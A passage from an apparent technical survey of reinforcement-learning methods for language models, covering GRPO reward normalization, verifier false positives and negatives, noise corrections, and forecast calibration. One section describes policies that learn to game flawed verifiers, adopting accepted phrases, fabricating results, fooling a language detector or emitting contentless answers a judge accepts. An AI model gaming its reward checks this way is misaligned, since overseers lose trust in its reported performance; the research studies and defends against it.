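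In training, the robust advantages alone raised the average score on five mathematics benchmarks by only 1.0 percentage point. The full method gained 4.0 points, but it also changes how it weights each answer's probability. Limiting the distances is most useful for reward models whose scores have no upper bound, because a single score on a ten-point scale cannot distort the group nearly as much. It would also reduce the credit for a genuinely outstanding answer.

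### The case for dividing

The strongest arguments for division apply to exact right-or-wrong rewards, where differences in spread reflect the policy's success rate. Bay and Yearick express the effect in what they call the group-standard-deviation identity. If k of the G answers are right, the standard deviation is s = √(k(G − k))/G, and the average of advantage times push is

- s × (average push towards right answers − average push towards wrong answers) with division
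- s² × (the same difference) with centring alone

When right answers earn 1 and wrong answers earn 0, each of the k right answers in a group of G has a centred reward of 1 − k/G. Multiplying this by their share of the group, k/G, gives their total weight in the update, which equals s², where s is the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The wrong answers have the same total weight with the opposite sign. Dividing by s changes the size of both weights from s² to s. In a group of eight, s is 0.33 with one right answer and 0.5 with four. If the average gradients of right and wrong answers differ by the same amount in both cases, the update with four right answers is 1.5 times as large as the update with one when rewards are divided by s, and 2.3 times as large when they are not.

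Division thus moves weight towards prompts that the policy nearly always fails or nearly always solves. In large groups, it changes what training maximises from the average success rate p to the average of 2·arcsin(√p). Raising a success rate from 5% to 6% then counts about twice as much as raising another from 50% to 51%. Bay and Yearick calculated that, across 215,608 mathematics problems with known solve rates, problems of extreme difficulty contributed 13.9% of the gradient without division and 24.7% with it. In their simulation of 6,000 simple prompts, GRPO improved the hardest ones, while Dr. GRPO, which only subtracts the group's mean, made little progress on them. A team that most wants to solve hard problems may prefer this weighting, although it adds as much weight to problems the policy nearly always solves.

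Ge, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Why GRPO Needs Normalization*, argue that division also sets a suitable step size for each prompt. Their argument depends on curvature, which is how quickly the gradient changes as the parameters move. A long step can overshoot where curvature is high, so the recommended step in optimisation theory is proportional to 1/curvature. In a simplified model with one right answer per question, they prove that near the current parameters a prompt's curvature is at most a constant times the standard deviation of its rewards. Dividing by the standard deviation therefore gives shorter steps where curvature may be high and longer steps where it must be low.

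They then compare how quickly each method is guaranteed to approach a point where the gradient is zero. After T steps, the limit on the squared gradient is proportional to 1/T for both methods, but for GRPO it is also multiplied by

C = 2.5 × (average standard deviation of the rewards, over all prompts and steps)

GRPO has the better guarantee if C is below 1, which means the average standard deviation is below 0.4. A prompt with a success rate of 20% or 80% has a standard deviation of exactly 0.4, and the standard deviation falls towards zero as the success rate approaches 0% or 100%. In a run with a 7-billion-parameter model, C fell below 1 early in training and ended at 0.47.

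This compares two guarantees, and actual speeds could differ. The proof also assumes that gradients are exact, rewards are error-free, and learning from one prompt does not affect the others. The researchers found that gradients from different prompts were nearly independent at the start of training but became linked later. They therefore propose a variant that samples each prompt in proportion to its standard deviation and then divides by it. The two operations cancel on average, so the update follows the gradient of plain accuracy, and the variant's guarantee does not need the independence assumption.

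Training a 1.5-billion-parameter model on GSM8K with groups of eight showed three phases:

1. For the first 100 steps, division made no visible difference. Many groups were tied, and the other prompts had similar success rates.
2. From step 100 to step 300, success rates spread out. By the end of this phase, division was about 3 percentage points ahead of centring alone on easy questions and 7 points ahead on hard ones.
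3. From step 300 to step 500, the gap narrowed but did not close.

Dividing by the group's standard deviation had a similar lead in a 7-billion-parameter model trained on harder problems. When most of the training problems were already solved, three runs of each scaling method showed no clear difference.

Part of this argument fails when the judge is noisy. If a prompt's answers are all equally good, the true gradient is zero, so there is nothing to learn at any step size. The spread of the scores then measures the judge's error rather than curvature, and dividing by that spread lengthens a step that is based only on error.

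A separate argument for division does apply to graded scores, but whether it holds depends on why the spread of scores differs from prompt to prompt. A reward model might spread its scores for recipes over four points and its scores for poems over 0.4, although the poems differ just as much in quality. Centring alone would then give a recipe ten times the advantage of a poem that is just as far above its group's average quality. Division corrects this, as long as the scoring errors for poems are smaller in the same proportion. If instead the poems really are more alike and the errors are as large as for recipes, division amplifies noise.

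### Other divisors

A run can also divide by a number other than the group's standard deviation. The table applies five options to a batch of the two groups from the start of this section. The last column compares the groups by their total squared advantages.

| Divisor | Scores of 6, 7 and 8 | Scores of 3 and 9 | Weight of second group relative to first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group's standard deviation | ±2.00 | ±1.00 | 1 |
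| None | ±1.00 | ±3.00 | 36 |
| Standard deviation of the batch | ±0.47 | ±1.40 | 36 |
| Group's standard deviation plus 1 | ±0.67 | ±0.75 | 5 |
| Group's standard deviation, or 1 if larger | ±1.00 | ±1.00 | 4 |

Dividing by the batch's standard deviation changes only the overall size of the update. The groups keep the same relative weights as with centring alone, because every advantage in the batch has the same divisor. The size can still matter, as Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) found in *Part I*, which compared common training techniques on mathematics problems. On easy problems, nearly all the answers soon became correct and the standard deviation fell towards zero, so dividing by it made the updates too large. Removing the division made training more stable and more accurate. On hard problems, the rewards stayed spread out and removing the division made little difference.

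Liu, Liu and colleagues also compared the two divisors after subtracting the group's mean. Dividing by the batch's standard deviation gave better results than dividing by the group's for models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. Hu and colleagues report a similar result for REINFORCE++ with the group's mean as baseline. On five sets of competition problems that a model attempted using Python, it averaged 24.1%, compared with 22.6% for GRPO. Most of the difference came from one competition, AIME 2025, and the method also used a different drift penalty, so the scaling may not explain all of it. Hu and colleagues also cite two later projects whose results favoured batch-wide scaling. In one, a large study, it performed slightly better. In the other, it stayed stable when the run cut off long answers, while accuracy declined with group-wise scaling.

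On GSM8K, by contrast, Ge and colleagues found that dividing by the group's standard deviation worked better than dividing by the batch's. The models and problem sets differed, and no experiment explains the conflict. Most of these tests used exact mathematical rewards, so they do not settle the choice for noisy judges. The tests by Li, Zhang and colleagues and by Wang are more relevant to that choice, and in both, centring alone worked better than also dividing by the group's standard deviation.

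The last two rows of the table are compromises. GRPO already adds a small constant ε to the divisor, but the usual value is too small to matter unless the rewards in a group are almost identical. In Wang's runs it was one millionth, while the rewards that caused the collapse were around 0.1. To limit noise, ε has to be about as large as the judge's typical error. Its effect also depends on the reward scale. A value of 1 is moderate on a ten-point scale, but with rewards of 0 and 1 it makes the method almost the same as centring alone.

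The last option is a noise floor, which sets a minimum for the divisor. Groups with a standard deviation above the floor get ordinary GRPO advantages, and groups below it get smaller ones. Setting the floor at the standard deviation of the judge's error is not enough, because the scores of eight equally good answers typically have about that much spread. A floor twice as high would cut the total squared advantage of such a group to about a quarter.

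### A rule for choosing

For exact right-or-wrong rewards, dividing by the group's standard deviation is a reasonable default if success rates vary widely and many problems remain unsolved. If most problems are already solved, whether to divide matters little, and a batch-wide divisor needs a lower limit to keep the updates from growing. When the outcome itself is partly random, dividing makes the model's forecasts overconfident, as a later section explains.

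For graded scores, the team can find out why the spread differs by extending the measurements described earlier. It divides a sample of prompts into those with a narrow spread of scores and those with a wide one, then rewords and rescores answers from both halves. Suppose the average spread is 1.2 points in the narrow half and 3 in the wide half:

- If the judge's error is about 1 point in both halves, the narrow groups are mostly noise. The team should centre the scores without dividing, or use one divisor for the whole batch.
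- If the error is 0.4 points in the narrow half and 1 point in the wide half, the judge is equally reliable in both and only the scale differs. Dividing by the group's standard deviation is then the better choice.
- If the result falls between these two, a noise floor is a reasonable compromise, but it needs a trial run because there is little evidence on how well it works.

If the main reward is often tied within a group, a team that adds a small extra reward should avoid dividing by the group's standard deviation, because in tied groups the division cancels any reduction in the extra reward's weight. If a reward model occasionally produces extreme scores, the team should limit them before centring. It should also retune the learning rate after changing the divisor, since otherwise a comparison between two methods may only show which step size was better.

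Many rewards based on opinion belong to the first case. Suppose the reward is the share of ten randomly chosen readers who approve of a condolence letter. If about half of all readers would approve, the sampling error is about 0.16. Even if all eight letters are equally popular, their rewards will differ because of this error, and dividing by the group's standard deviation would turn those differences into full-size advantages.

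## Training on right-or-wrong verdicts that are sometimes mistaken

A verifier that can only accept or reject an answer gives a false positive when it accepts a wrong answer and a false negative when it rejects a right one. The harm to training depends on how often these errors happen and on whether they are random, concentrated on particular questions, or tied to something the policy can learn to put in its answers.

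### How random errors shrink the update

Let FP be the share of wrong answers that the verifier accepts, and FN the share of right answers that it rejects. Suppose the errors are random, so that the chance of an error depends only on whether the answer is right. (Verdicts that vary because people disagree are a different matter, which the next section covers.) A right answer then earns 1 − FN on average and a wrong answer earns FP. The difference between them is

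J = (1 − FN) − FP = 1 − FP − FN

Statisticians call this Youden's index. If the policy answers correctly with probability p, the average reward is FP + J·p. Subtracting that average leaves

- J(1 − p) for a right answer
- −J·p for a wrong answer

With a perfect verifier, the two values would be 1 − p and −p. Random errors therefore multiply the average centred update by J without changing its direction. If FP is 0.2 and FN is 0.1, J is 0.7 and the average update is 30% smaller.

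When J is positive, training makes right answers more likely. When J is zero, right and wrong answers get the same reward on average, so the policy only drifts. When J is negative, training makes wrong answers more likely. J can be low even if the verifier is usually right. For example, if the policy solves 90% of the problems, a verifier that accepts every answer is right 90% of the time, but its J is zero.

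Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, give error rates for two verifiers on MATH-500, a test set of 500 problems from MATH. El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2026), in *Noise-corrected GRPO*, measured three reward models after converting their scores to accept or reject:

| Verifier | False positives | False negatives | J |
|---|---|---|---|
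| Rule-based checker, MATH-500 | 0% | 10.4% | 0.90 |
| Language-model verifier, MATH-500 | 33.6% | 16.2% | 0.50 |
| AceMath-7B reward model, GSM8K | 2.0% | 39.2% | 0.59 |
| Llama-3.1-8B reward model, GSM8K | 21.6% | 32.4% | 0.46 |
| Mistral-7B reward model, code | 53.0% | 23.3% | 0.24 |

All five have a positive J, even the model that accepts more than half of all wrong programs. But the wrong answers in the last three rows were made by altering numbers in right answers or adding bugs to them, so the rates may differ on a policy's own mistakes.

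### Slower learning or a lower ceiling

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, work out what these errors do over a whole training run. Their model treats training as continuous and the group as very large. After standardization, the average advantages of right and wrong answers differ by J/σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the noisy rewards. The success rate p then changes at the speed

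dp/dt = η · (J/σ) · [p(1 − p)]²

Here η is the learning rate. One factor of p(1 − p) appears because the update needs both right and wrong answers to compare. The other appears because a given change in log-odds moves a probability most when that probability is near one half.

Every factor except J is positive, so the sign of J determines whether p rises or falls. If J is above zero, p climbs towards 1 from any starting point except 0, and errors only change how long this takes. Rad and colleagues sum this up as "rate, not fate". The delay can be long. Late in training, the share of wrong answers falls in proportion to 1/t² without false negatives, but only 1/t with them. Cutting that share to a tenth therefore requires increasing total training about threefold without false negatives and tenfold with them. The model also predicts that when a problem has several correct solution methods,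 the initially most common one eventually crowds out the others.

Rad and colleagues tested the prediction by adding artificial errors to the verdicts while training Qwen-2.5-3B to write Python code. Training lasted two passes over the data. Accuracy on held-out problems rose when J was positive and fell when it was negative. The evidence that errors affect only the speed of learning is weaker. Gupta and Joshi report that, at a J of 0.3, the model scored 16.0 when most errors were false negatives and 14.6 when most were false positives, compared with 20.8 without errors. Two passes may have been too few for the noisy runs to catch up.

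The formula can explain why false positives do more harm here than false negatives. When most answers are wrong, false positives are numerous and raise σ, the spread of the rewards. At a success rate of 10%, for example, a false-positive rate of 0.1 and a false-negative rate of 0.6 give J/σ = 0.89. Swapping the two rates leaves J at 0.3 but lowers J/σ to 0.62.

El Mansouri and colleagues prove that if training penalizes drift from the reference copy, random errors lower the final success rate, however long training lasts. The errors weaken the effect of the rewards, while the penalty stays just as strong. This is compatible with the prediction of full recovery, which applies to training without that penalty.

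*Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* reports a direct test with small Qwen2.5 models on GSM8K. The accuracy gap between training on noisy and clean verdicts persisted even with many more answers per prompt, which shows that larger groups don't eliminate the effect of verifier errors. The test is weaker evidence about longer training, because extra answers make each update more precise without restoring the factor J.

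### The extra loss from standardization

With centring alone, random errors shrink the average update by the same factor J on every prompt. El Mansouri and colleagues show that with standardization the factor is

J × (standard deviation of error-free rewards) / (standard deviation of actual rewards)

This depends on the success rate. For a large group, an FP of 0.2 and an FN of 0.1, the gap between the average advantages of right and wrong answers is:

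| Success rate | 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gap without errors | 4.59 | 2.50 | 2.00 | 2.50 | 4.59 |
| Gap with errors | 1.65 | 1.48 | 1.41 | 1.64 | 2.05 |
| Loss | 64% | 41% | 30% | 34% | 55% |

At a success rate of 5%, the verifier accepts 23.5% of all answers, and only about one in five of those is right. The false positives nearly double the standard deviation of the rewards, from 0.22 to 0.42, and dividing by this larger value shrinks the gap in advantage between right and wrong answers. The main argument for dividing was that it gives more weight to prompts the policy rarely solves. Without verifier errors, the gap at a 5% success rate is 2.3 times the gap at 50%. With errors, it is only 1.2 times as large, so even modest error rates remove most of that benefit.

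### Giving unbalanced groups less weight

The same weakness appears in single groups. *Mitigating Think-Answer Mismatch in LLM Reasoning Through Noise-Aware Advantage Reweighting* (Shen, Shen and colleagues, 2025) adds up how far one false positive moves each advantage in a group. If a verifier accepts only one of eight answers, and that answer is wrong, every advantage should be zero. GRPO instead gives the accepted answer +2.65 and each of the others −0.38, a total error of 5.3. If the verifier accepts four of the eight answers and one of those four is wrong, the same formula gives a total error of about 3.5 (the paper's figure is 3.3).

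Their method, S-GRPO, gives unbalanced groups less weight. It assumes that the verifier flips every verdict with the same probability q, which the user chooses. For a group with k accepted answers out of G, it works as follows:

1. Estimate the true share of right answers as t = (k/G − q) / (1 − 2q), and set it to 0 or 1 if it falls outside that range.
2. Compute the weight w = (1 − 2q) · √(t(1 − t)) / √((k/G)(1 − k/G)).
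3. Multiply every advantage in the group by w.

This weight minimizes the expected squared difference between the weighted advantages and the true ones. In a group of eight it takes these values:

| Accepted answers | 1 or 7 | 2 or 6 | 3 or 5 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight if q = 0.10 | 0.42 | 0.72 | 0.78 | 0.80 |
| Weight if q = 0.15 | 0 | 0.57 | 0.68 | 0.70 |

With J = 1 − 2q, the weight equals the factor by which errors have already shrunk the standardized update, so S-GRPO shrinks it a second time. That makes sense if the aim is to keep unreliable groups from disturbing training, but it moves the average update further from its error-free size. It also hinders learning on hard problems. With q at 0.15, a policy that solves a problem once in eight attempts learns nothing from that success.

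Shen and colleagues flipped 20% of the verdicts at random and found that GRPO made no real progress in the first 100 steps, while S-GRPO kept learning. They also trained three models on mathematics without adding errors. S-GRPO's average accuracy on four benchmarks was 49.7% for the first model, 9.8% for the second and 56.0% for the third, compared with 47.3%, 7.6% and 53.5% for Dr. GRPO. They ran both methods themselves only for the first model. For the other two, they compared the average of S-GRPO's three best checkpoints with Dr. GRPO scores from earlier papers, which favours S-GRPO.

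Shen and colleagues are mainly concerned with errors in which flawed reasoning reaches the right final answer, and these are probably not random. According to *FAPO*, rewarding such answers speeds up early progress but teaches the policy unreliable habits such as guessing or skipping steps. A weight that depends only on how many answers the verifier accepted does not distinguish a guess from a sound solution.

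### Correcting for known error rates

A team that knows both error rates can try to reverse the shrinkage. El Mansouri and colleagues adapt a method from research on classifiers that learn from wrong labels:

1. Set aside some prompts with known right answers (20% of the data in their runs), and spoil half of the answers by changing numbers or adding bugs.
2. Have the reward model judge all of these answers, and count its false positives and false negatives.
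3. During training, replace each reward r with (r − FP)/J.
4. Subtract the group's mean. Then either stop or divide by an estimate of the standard deviation that error-free rewards would have had.

If the verifier accepts 20% of wrong answers (FP = 0.2) and rejects 10% of right ones (FN = 0.1), an accepted answer gets a reward of 1.14 and a rejected one gets −0.29. Right answers then average 0.9 × 1.14 − 0.1 × 0.29 = 1, and wrong answers average 0, as they would with a perfect verifier.

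Ordinary standardization would cancel the third step, because it removes any shift or rescaling of the rewards. El Mansouri and colleagues therefore base the divisor on the variance of the corrected rewards minus the part that the verifier's errors add. This estimate is unreliable in small groups. With the rates above and one accepted answer out of eight, it is negative, so the size of the update depends on the minimum the programmer has set.

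With centring alone, the correction divides the usual advantage by J. The researchers use one pair of error rates for all prompts, so every advantage in the run grows by the same factor. A team could get the same effect without measuring the error rates by raising the learning rate and weakening the drift penalty.

In tests on GSM8K with artificial errors in the verdicts, the centred version of the correction raised the accuracy of a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 model from 62.2% to 68.3% at a J of 0.3, compared with 74.3% without errors. But a 1-billion-parameter Llama model reached 71.0% with errors and the correction, and 65.7% with error-free verdicts. The researchers suggest that the correction also acts as a form of regularization, though larger steps would be a simpler explanation.

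With real reward models, the centred correction added 2.3 to 6.7 points on GSM8K and 0.1 to 1.5 points on code. The version with the new divisor added 2.7 and 2.8 points in two tests. Those two tests also included a run that corrected the rewards and then standardized them as usual, which should leave the advantages unchanged. That run scored 3.65 points below the uncorrected run in one test and 0.76 points above it in the other, so chance can probably produce differences as large as most of the reported gains.

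*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proposes two corrections. The backward correction removes the bias from the reward, as in the third step above. It needs both error rates, and the corrected rewards vary widely when J is small. For example, with an FP of 0.4 and an FN of 0.5, J is 0.1 and the corrected rewards are +6 and −4.

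The forward correction instead reweights the terms of the gradient and needs only the false-negative rate, FN. In a simple version, each accepted answer gets a weight of FN and each rejected answer gets a weight of −(1 − FN). If FN is 0.1, these weights are +0.1 and −0.9. Whatever the false-positive rate, right answers then average 0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0, and wrong answers average −J. The update pushes the policy away from wrong answers, which makes right answers more likely. False positives make the update smaller without changing its direction. Standardizing these weights would turn them back into ordinary GRPO advantages, so Cai and colleagues apply both corrections after standardization.

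Cai and colleagues estimate the false-negative rate during training by having a small language model recheck answers that a rule-based checker rejected. According to Gupta and Joshi, rechecking about 10% of the rejections is enough. When the checker wrongly rejected answers in a particular format, the forward correction raised the score from 20.4 to 31.2. With the natural errors of real verifiers, the gains over the rule-based reward were only 1.2 to 2.8 points.

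### Why studies of robustness disagree

Some researchers conclude that training tolerates a lot of error. Lv and colleagues (2025), in *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, reversed the rewards on a share of the questions, so that wrong answers earned 1 and right answers earned 0. Gupta and Joshi report that with 40% of questions reversed, Qwen2.5-7B still improved from 4.8% to 72.0% on MATH-500, compared with 75.9% for clean rewards. J is −1 on reversed questions and 1 on the others, so its average in this case is 0.2. When half of the questions were reversed, the average was zero and the model did not learn, as the theory predicts. The theory does not explain why Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with 30% of questions reversed, where the average J is still 0.4.

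Reversing whole groups does less harm than reversing single verdicts. Gupta and Joshi cite experiments on code in which reversing up to 15% of groups kept the best reward within 2 points of the clean run, while reversing 10% of individual verdicts lowered it by 3.0 to 4.7 points. Ties may explain the difference. Reversing every verdict in a group of eight wrong answers leaves them tied, but reversing only one gives that wrong answer an advantage of +2.65.

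Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, dispute the claim of robustness. They re-examined a dataset whose labels earlier researchers had treated as entirely wrong. The labels were answers by Qwen2.5-Math-7B that did not match the answer key. GPT-5 Pro listed every valid answer to each problem, and a symbolic checker and a second model compared the labels with those lists. At least 16.4% of the supposedly wrong labels were correct, because the key had omitted a valid answer or the original checker had failed to recognize an equivalent form.

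Zhu and Kang removed these labels and trained the same model on the remaining 12,769 problems. Its accuracy was lower than with clean labels by 9.0 points on MATH-500, 10.0 on AIME and 8.5 on AMC, another set of competition problems. The model did no better than one rewarded only for putting its answer in the required format. In runs that mixed clean and wrong labels, the average drop in accuracy grew steadily from 1.5 points with 10% wrong labels to 9.8 points with 100%.

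The wrong labels were the model's own mistakes, so it matched them easily. Its average reward was 149% higher than on clean data, and its answers became less varied. Zhu and Kang describe this as a confirmation-bias loop, in which training rewards the errors the model already tends to make. Given several attempts per problem, the trained model solved fewer problems than the untrained one.

When half of the labels were wrong, the forward correction, which is based on error rates, did not consistently beat plain GRPO, even though Zhu and Kang gave it the true rates. The correction assumes that all right answers have the same chance of being rejected. But the verifier rejects every right answer to a question with a wrong label and none to a question with a correct label, so a single average rate is wrong for both.

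They found similar losses with natural errors. Two people checked 600 examples from BIRD, a dataset for turning questions into database queries, and corrected 62% of them. Across five models with 32 to 685 billion parameters, training on the original examples gave accuracy 5.7 to 12.1 points lower than training on the corrected set.

Gupta and Joshi argue that the two sides studied different kinds of error, since Lv and colleagues reversed rewards at random while Zhu and Kang used labels that followed the model's own mistakes. This explains much of the conflict, but the measured losses were also similar. Lv and colleagues' model lost 3.8 points on MATH-500 when rewards were reversed for 40% of questions, a loss they call tolerable. Zhu and Kang's model lost a little over 3 points on the same benchmark with half of the labels wrong, which they call destructive.

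At an error rate of 50%, reversed rewards are more harmful than wrong labels because they stopped learning altogether. Reversing the rewards on a question rewards every wrong answer, whereas a wrong label rewards only the answers that match it. If a fifth of the wrong answers match, J on that question is 1 − 0.2 − 1 = −0.2 instead of −1.

A wrong label that the policy never produces wastes the question, because every answer gets a 0 and the group is tied. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?*, call such labels inactive. On a set of 800 problems, raising the share of inactive labels from 10% to 50% lowered the average score of a 4-billion-parameter model from 44.5 to 36.1.

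The researchers also noticed that early in training the policy improved on mislabelled questions about as fast as on the others, because skills learned on clean questions carried over. Their remedy uses this by replacing a label with the policy's most common answer if that answer is becoming more frequent and has been the most common one over training so far. With 50% inactive labels, this raised the score from 36.1 to 44.9. Across all error rates, the average gain on mathematics was 3.6 points for inactive labels and 3.9 for labels that the policy could produce. The method suits questions with one right answer, but on a matter of opinion it would replace a minority view with the answer the policy already gives most often.

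How much error a run can tolerate also depends on the model's earlier training. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (Rahman, Shen and colleagues, 2026) found that Llama's performance on mathematics and Qwen's on graph puzzles dropped once half or more of the labels were wrong. Each model had little earlier training relevant to its task. Llama's training rewards were similar however many labels were wrong, which suggests that it was memorizing them. A rising training reward therefore doesn't prove that the labels are good.

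The narrow choice of models is a serious weakness in the evidence, since 44 of the 46 studies in the survey that trained a policy used a Qwen model. Gupta and Joshi also found conflicting advice on whether a verifier should prioritize avoiding false positives or maximizing J.

### Gains from random rewards

Rewards that ignore the answer have a J of zero, so they should not improve a model. But Gupta and Joshi report that random rewards raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Llama and OLMo2 models gained little or got worse, and the Qwen model's gains mostly disappeared on AIME 2025, a competition held after the model's release.

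Researchers have offered three explanations for the gains from random rewards. The first is that GRPO clips large changes. Random updates cancel on average, but clipping removes some of them, and the rest may strengthen habits the model already had, such as reasoning in the style of computer code. The second is that training may have helped the model recall solutions it had seen before. Given the first 60% of a MATH-500 problem, the Qwen model could complete the rest in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. A third group considers the effect of clipping too small and points to the strength of the model, because they also found gains in models outside the Qwen family.

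Until researchers settle this question, a score on an old benchmark is weak evidence that the model learned anything from a noisy verifier. Gupta and Joshi recommend comparing each run with one that uses random rewards, and testing on problems published after the model's training data was collected.

### Errors that the policy can learn to cause

A policy can learn to exploit a verifier's errors if they follow a feature of the answer, but not if they are random, because then nothing in the answer predicts them. Suppose the policy solves 20% of problems, and 10% of its answers, right and wrong alike, contain a feature that the verifier always accepts. The verifier scores well at first, with an FP of 0.1 and a J of 0.9. But an answer with the feature always earns 1, while an answer without it earns 1 only 20% of the time. The average reward is 0.28, so an answer with the feature gets a centred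 advantage of +0.72 whether it is right or wrong. Training makes the feature more common until nearly every answer has it, which brings FP close to 1 and J close to zero.

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, tested this on sums with decimal numbers, where they could check every answer exactly. They trained two models with DAPO and added one type of error to the verdicts at a time. Random errors at moderate rates mostly delayed learning. When the verifier accepted near misses, its false-positive rate rose to almost 1 within about 50 steps. In nearly every group, all the answers then received the same reward, and accuracy levelled off below that of the run without added errors.

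When the verifier accepted any answer that contained a chosen word, final accuracy depended on the word. Gupta and Joshi report 85.6% with a clean verifier, 64.3% with one word and 0.6% with another. The policy adopted the whole style of answer in which the word normally appears, rather than just adding the word to its usual solutions. With the first word, that style still contained mostly sound arithmetic, but with the second it replaced the working with made-up results.

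Egashira and colleagues then repeated the test with many short phrases. They could largely predict the outcome from how common the phrase was at the start and whether answers containing it were better or worse than average by the true standard.

| | Answers with the phrase are better than average | Answers with the phrase are worse than average |
|---|---|---|
| Common at the start | Accuracy levels off too low | Accuracy collapses |
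| Rare at the start | The phrase spreads, and accuracy levels off too low | The phrase dies out and does little harm |

The verifier's error rate at the start of training is therefore a poor guide to how well the trained model will do. In one test, the researchers made the verifier accept near misses on only one side of the true answer, which halved the accepted range. The verifier made fewer mistakes at first, but the trained models did worse, probably because they learned to consistently overestimate or underestimate.

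False negatives are less dangerous than false positives because the policy gains nothing by producing them. In an extreme test with two models, the verifier rejected every answer written in English, so its false-negative rate began near 1. One model switched to Chinese, the other found a way to fool the language detector, and both then improved at arithmetic. False negatives still do harm when the policy cannot avoid them. If a verifier rejects every answer in some subject, the policy learns nothing about that subject.

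Real verifiers can fail as the artificial ones do. In one study in the survey, 5 of 10 training runs on MATH with a language-model judge collapsed after the policy found contentless answers that the judge accepted. But a policy does not always find or exploit a weakness. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) studied programming problems whose tests let some wrong programs pass. The weak tests inflated the training reward by 8.4 points, according to Gupta and Joshi, but hardly changed accuracy on held-out problems, and false positives did not increase over 800 steps. Zhang found that stricter tests removed the inflation but added little to the model's ability.

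One remedy is to train the judge on the patterns that fool it. In the study with the 10 runs, this prevented the collapses, although a fresh search still found patterns that fooled the improved judge 9% to 31% of the time. Another remedy is to use a trusted verifier for some of the training steps. Egashira and colleagues found that one trusted step in ten was enough when accuracy would otherwise have levelled off too low. When accuracy would otherwise have collapsed, one trusted step in ten only slowed the decline, and preventing the collapse required the trusted verifier at every second step.

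In most of these runs, the policy kept the feature that fooled the verifier and learned to combine it with correct work. The flawed verifier then accepted every answer, so all the answers in each of its groups got the same reward and those groups had no effect on training. The policy learned only from the trusted steps.

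## Training on outcomes and opinions that vary from one draw to the next

When an experiment can go either way, or careful readers disagree about a letter, the reward varies by chance even when the verifier makes no error. Training should keep this variation because the model should learn how often each result occurs.

To learn from outcomes that vary, the policy usually states a probability, and a scoring rule computes a reward from that probability and the recorded outcome. A scoring rule is proper if stating the true probability gives the highest reward on average. One proper rule is the log-likelihood, the logarithm of the probability that the policy gave to the recorded outcome. A forecast of 0.9 receives ln 0.9 = −0.11 if the event happens and ln 0.1 = −2.30 if it does not. The algorithm scores every answer in a group against the same recorded outcome, so the chance in that outcome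 affects all their rewards together. Subtracting the group's mean reward still leaves the updates pointing in the right direction on average, but dividing by the group's standard deviation changes what the policy learns.

### Forecasts that drift to the extremes

Bereket and Leskovec demonstrated the effect on two tasks. The first was a simulation with 10,000 yes-or-no questions in 20 categories. Each category had its own true rate of "yes" answers, and the answer to each question was a single random draw at that rate. The policy, a minimal stand-in for a language model, chose one of 99 tokens for each category, representing the probabilities 0.01 to 0.99.

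The second task used real biological data from an earlier study, in which researchers used the gene-editing tool CRISPR to reduce the activity of about 2,000 genes in human cells and recorded how other genes responded. Bereket and Leskovec gave the language model Qwen3-4B the name of one gene and a list of 15 others that mark a particular pattern of cell activity. The model had to state the probability, from 1% to 99%, that reducing the first gene's activity would strongly affect the pattern. The correct answer was "yes" for half of the questions. The test questions concerned genes that did not appear in training.

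They trained each policy with four ways of computing the advantage, always with the log-likelihood as the reward. The table gives the calibration error and ranking score of the resulting forecasts. To compute the calibration error, they sorted the forecasts into ten bins and averaged the gaps between each bin's average forecast and its actual share of "yes" answers. The ranking score is the chance that a random "yes" question gets a higher forecast than a random "no" question, so guessing scores 0.5.

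| Advantage | Calibration error, simulation | Calibration error, genes | Ranking score, simulation | Ranking score, genes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standardized (GRPO) | 0.239 | 0.292 | 0.75 | 0.69 |
| Centred only | 0.002 | 0.036 | 0.82 | 0.72 |
| Leave-one-out (RLOO) | 0.002 | 0.040 | 0.82 | 0.72 |
| Learned value model (PPO) | 0.005 | 0.038 | 0.82 | 0.72 |

In the simulation, GRPO ended up forecasting 0.99 for every category with a true rate above one half and 0.01 for every category below it. If true rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, these forecasts differ from them by 0.24 on average, which is almost exactly the measured error. The ranking score fell because a category with a true rate of 0.55 got the same forecast as one with a rate of 0.95.

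Accuracy did not reveal the problem. When Bereket and Leskovec counted any forecast above 0.5 as a "yes", all four methods were right about 75% of the time in the simulation and 67% or 68% on the genes. The reward on held-out questions was a better warning, because it began to fall early in the GRPO run on genes. Stopping that run earlier might have limited the problem, but they tested it at the same late step as the others to see where its forecasts would settle.

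They also checked whether clipping was responsible. In the simulation they varied the number of updates per batch and the tightness of the clipping, and GRPO's calibration error was 0.239 every time.

### Why division favours the bolder forecast

Suppose an event has a true probability of 0.7, and the policy forecasts either 0.7 or 0.9. The log-likelihood rewards are:

| Forecast | Event happens (70%) | Event does not happen (30%) | Average reward |
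|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | −0.357 | −1.204 | −0.611 |
| 0.9 | −0.105 | −2.303 | −0.765 |

The honest forecast earns 0.154 more on average. In a group of two with one forecast of each kind, the bold forecast earns 0.25 more in 70% of cases and 1.10 less in the other 30%. With centring alone, its expected advantage is −0.077, so training makes it less likely. But with only two forecasts, standardization keeps only the sign of the difference, as *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out. The bold forecast then gets +1 when it earns more and −1 when it earns less, so its expected advantage is 0.7 − 0.3 = +0.4, and training makes it more likely.

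A forecast of 0.99 beats one of 0.9 in the same way, so training keeps pushing forecasts toward 1. Sampling more copies of the same two forecasts doesn't help, because each outcome still produces only two different rewards, and standardization rescales the gap between them to the same size whichever outcome occurred.

Bereket and Leskovec derived an approximation for large groups with any mix of forecasts. Let σ₁ be the typical standard deviation of a group's rewards when the event happens, and σ₀ the same when it does not. If p is the true probability, the expected standardized advantage of a forecast q is about

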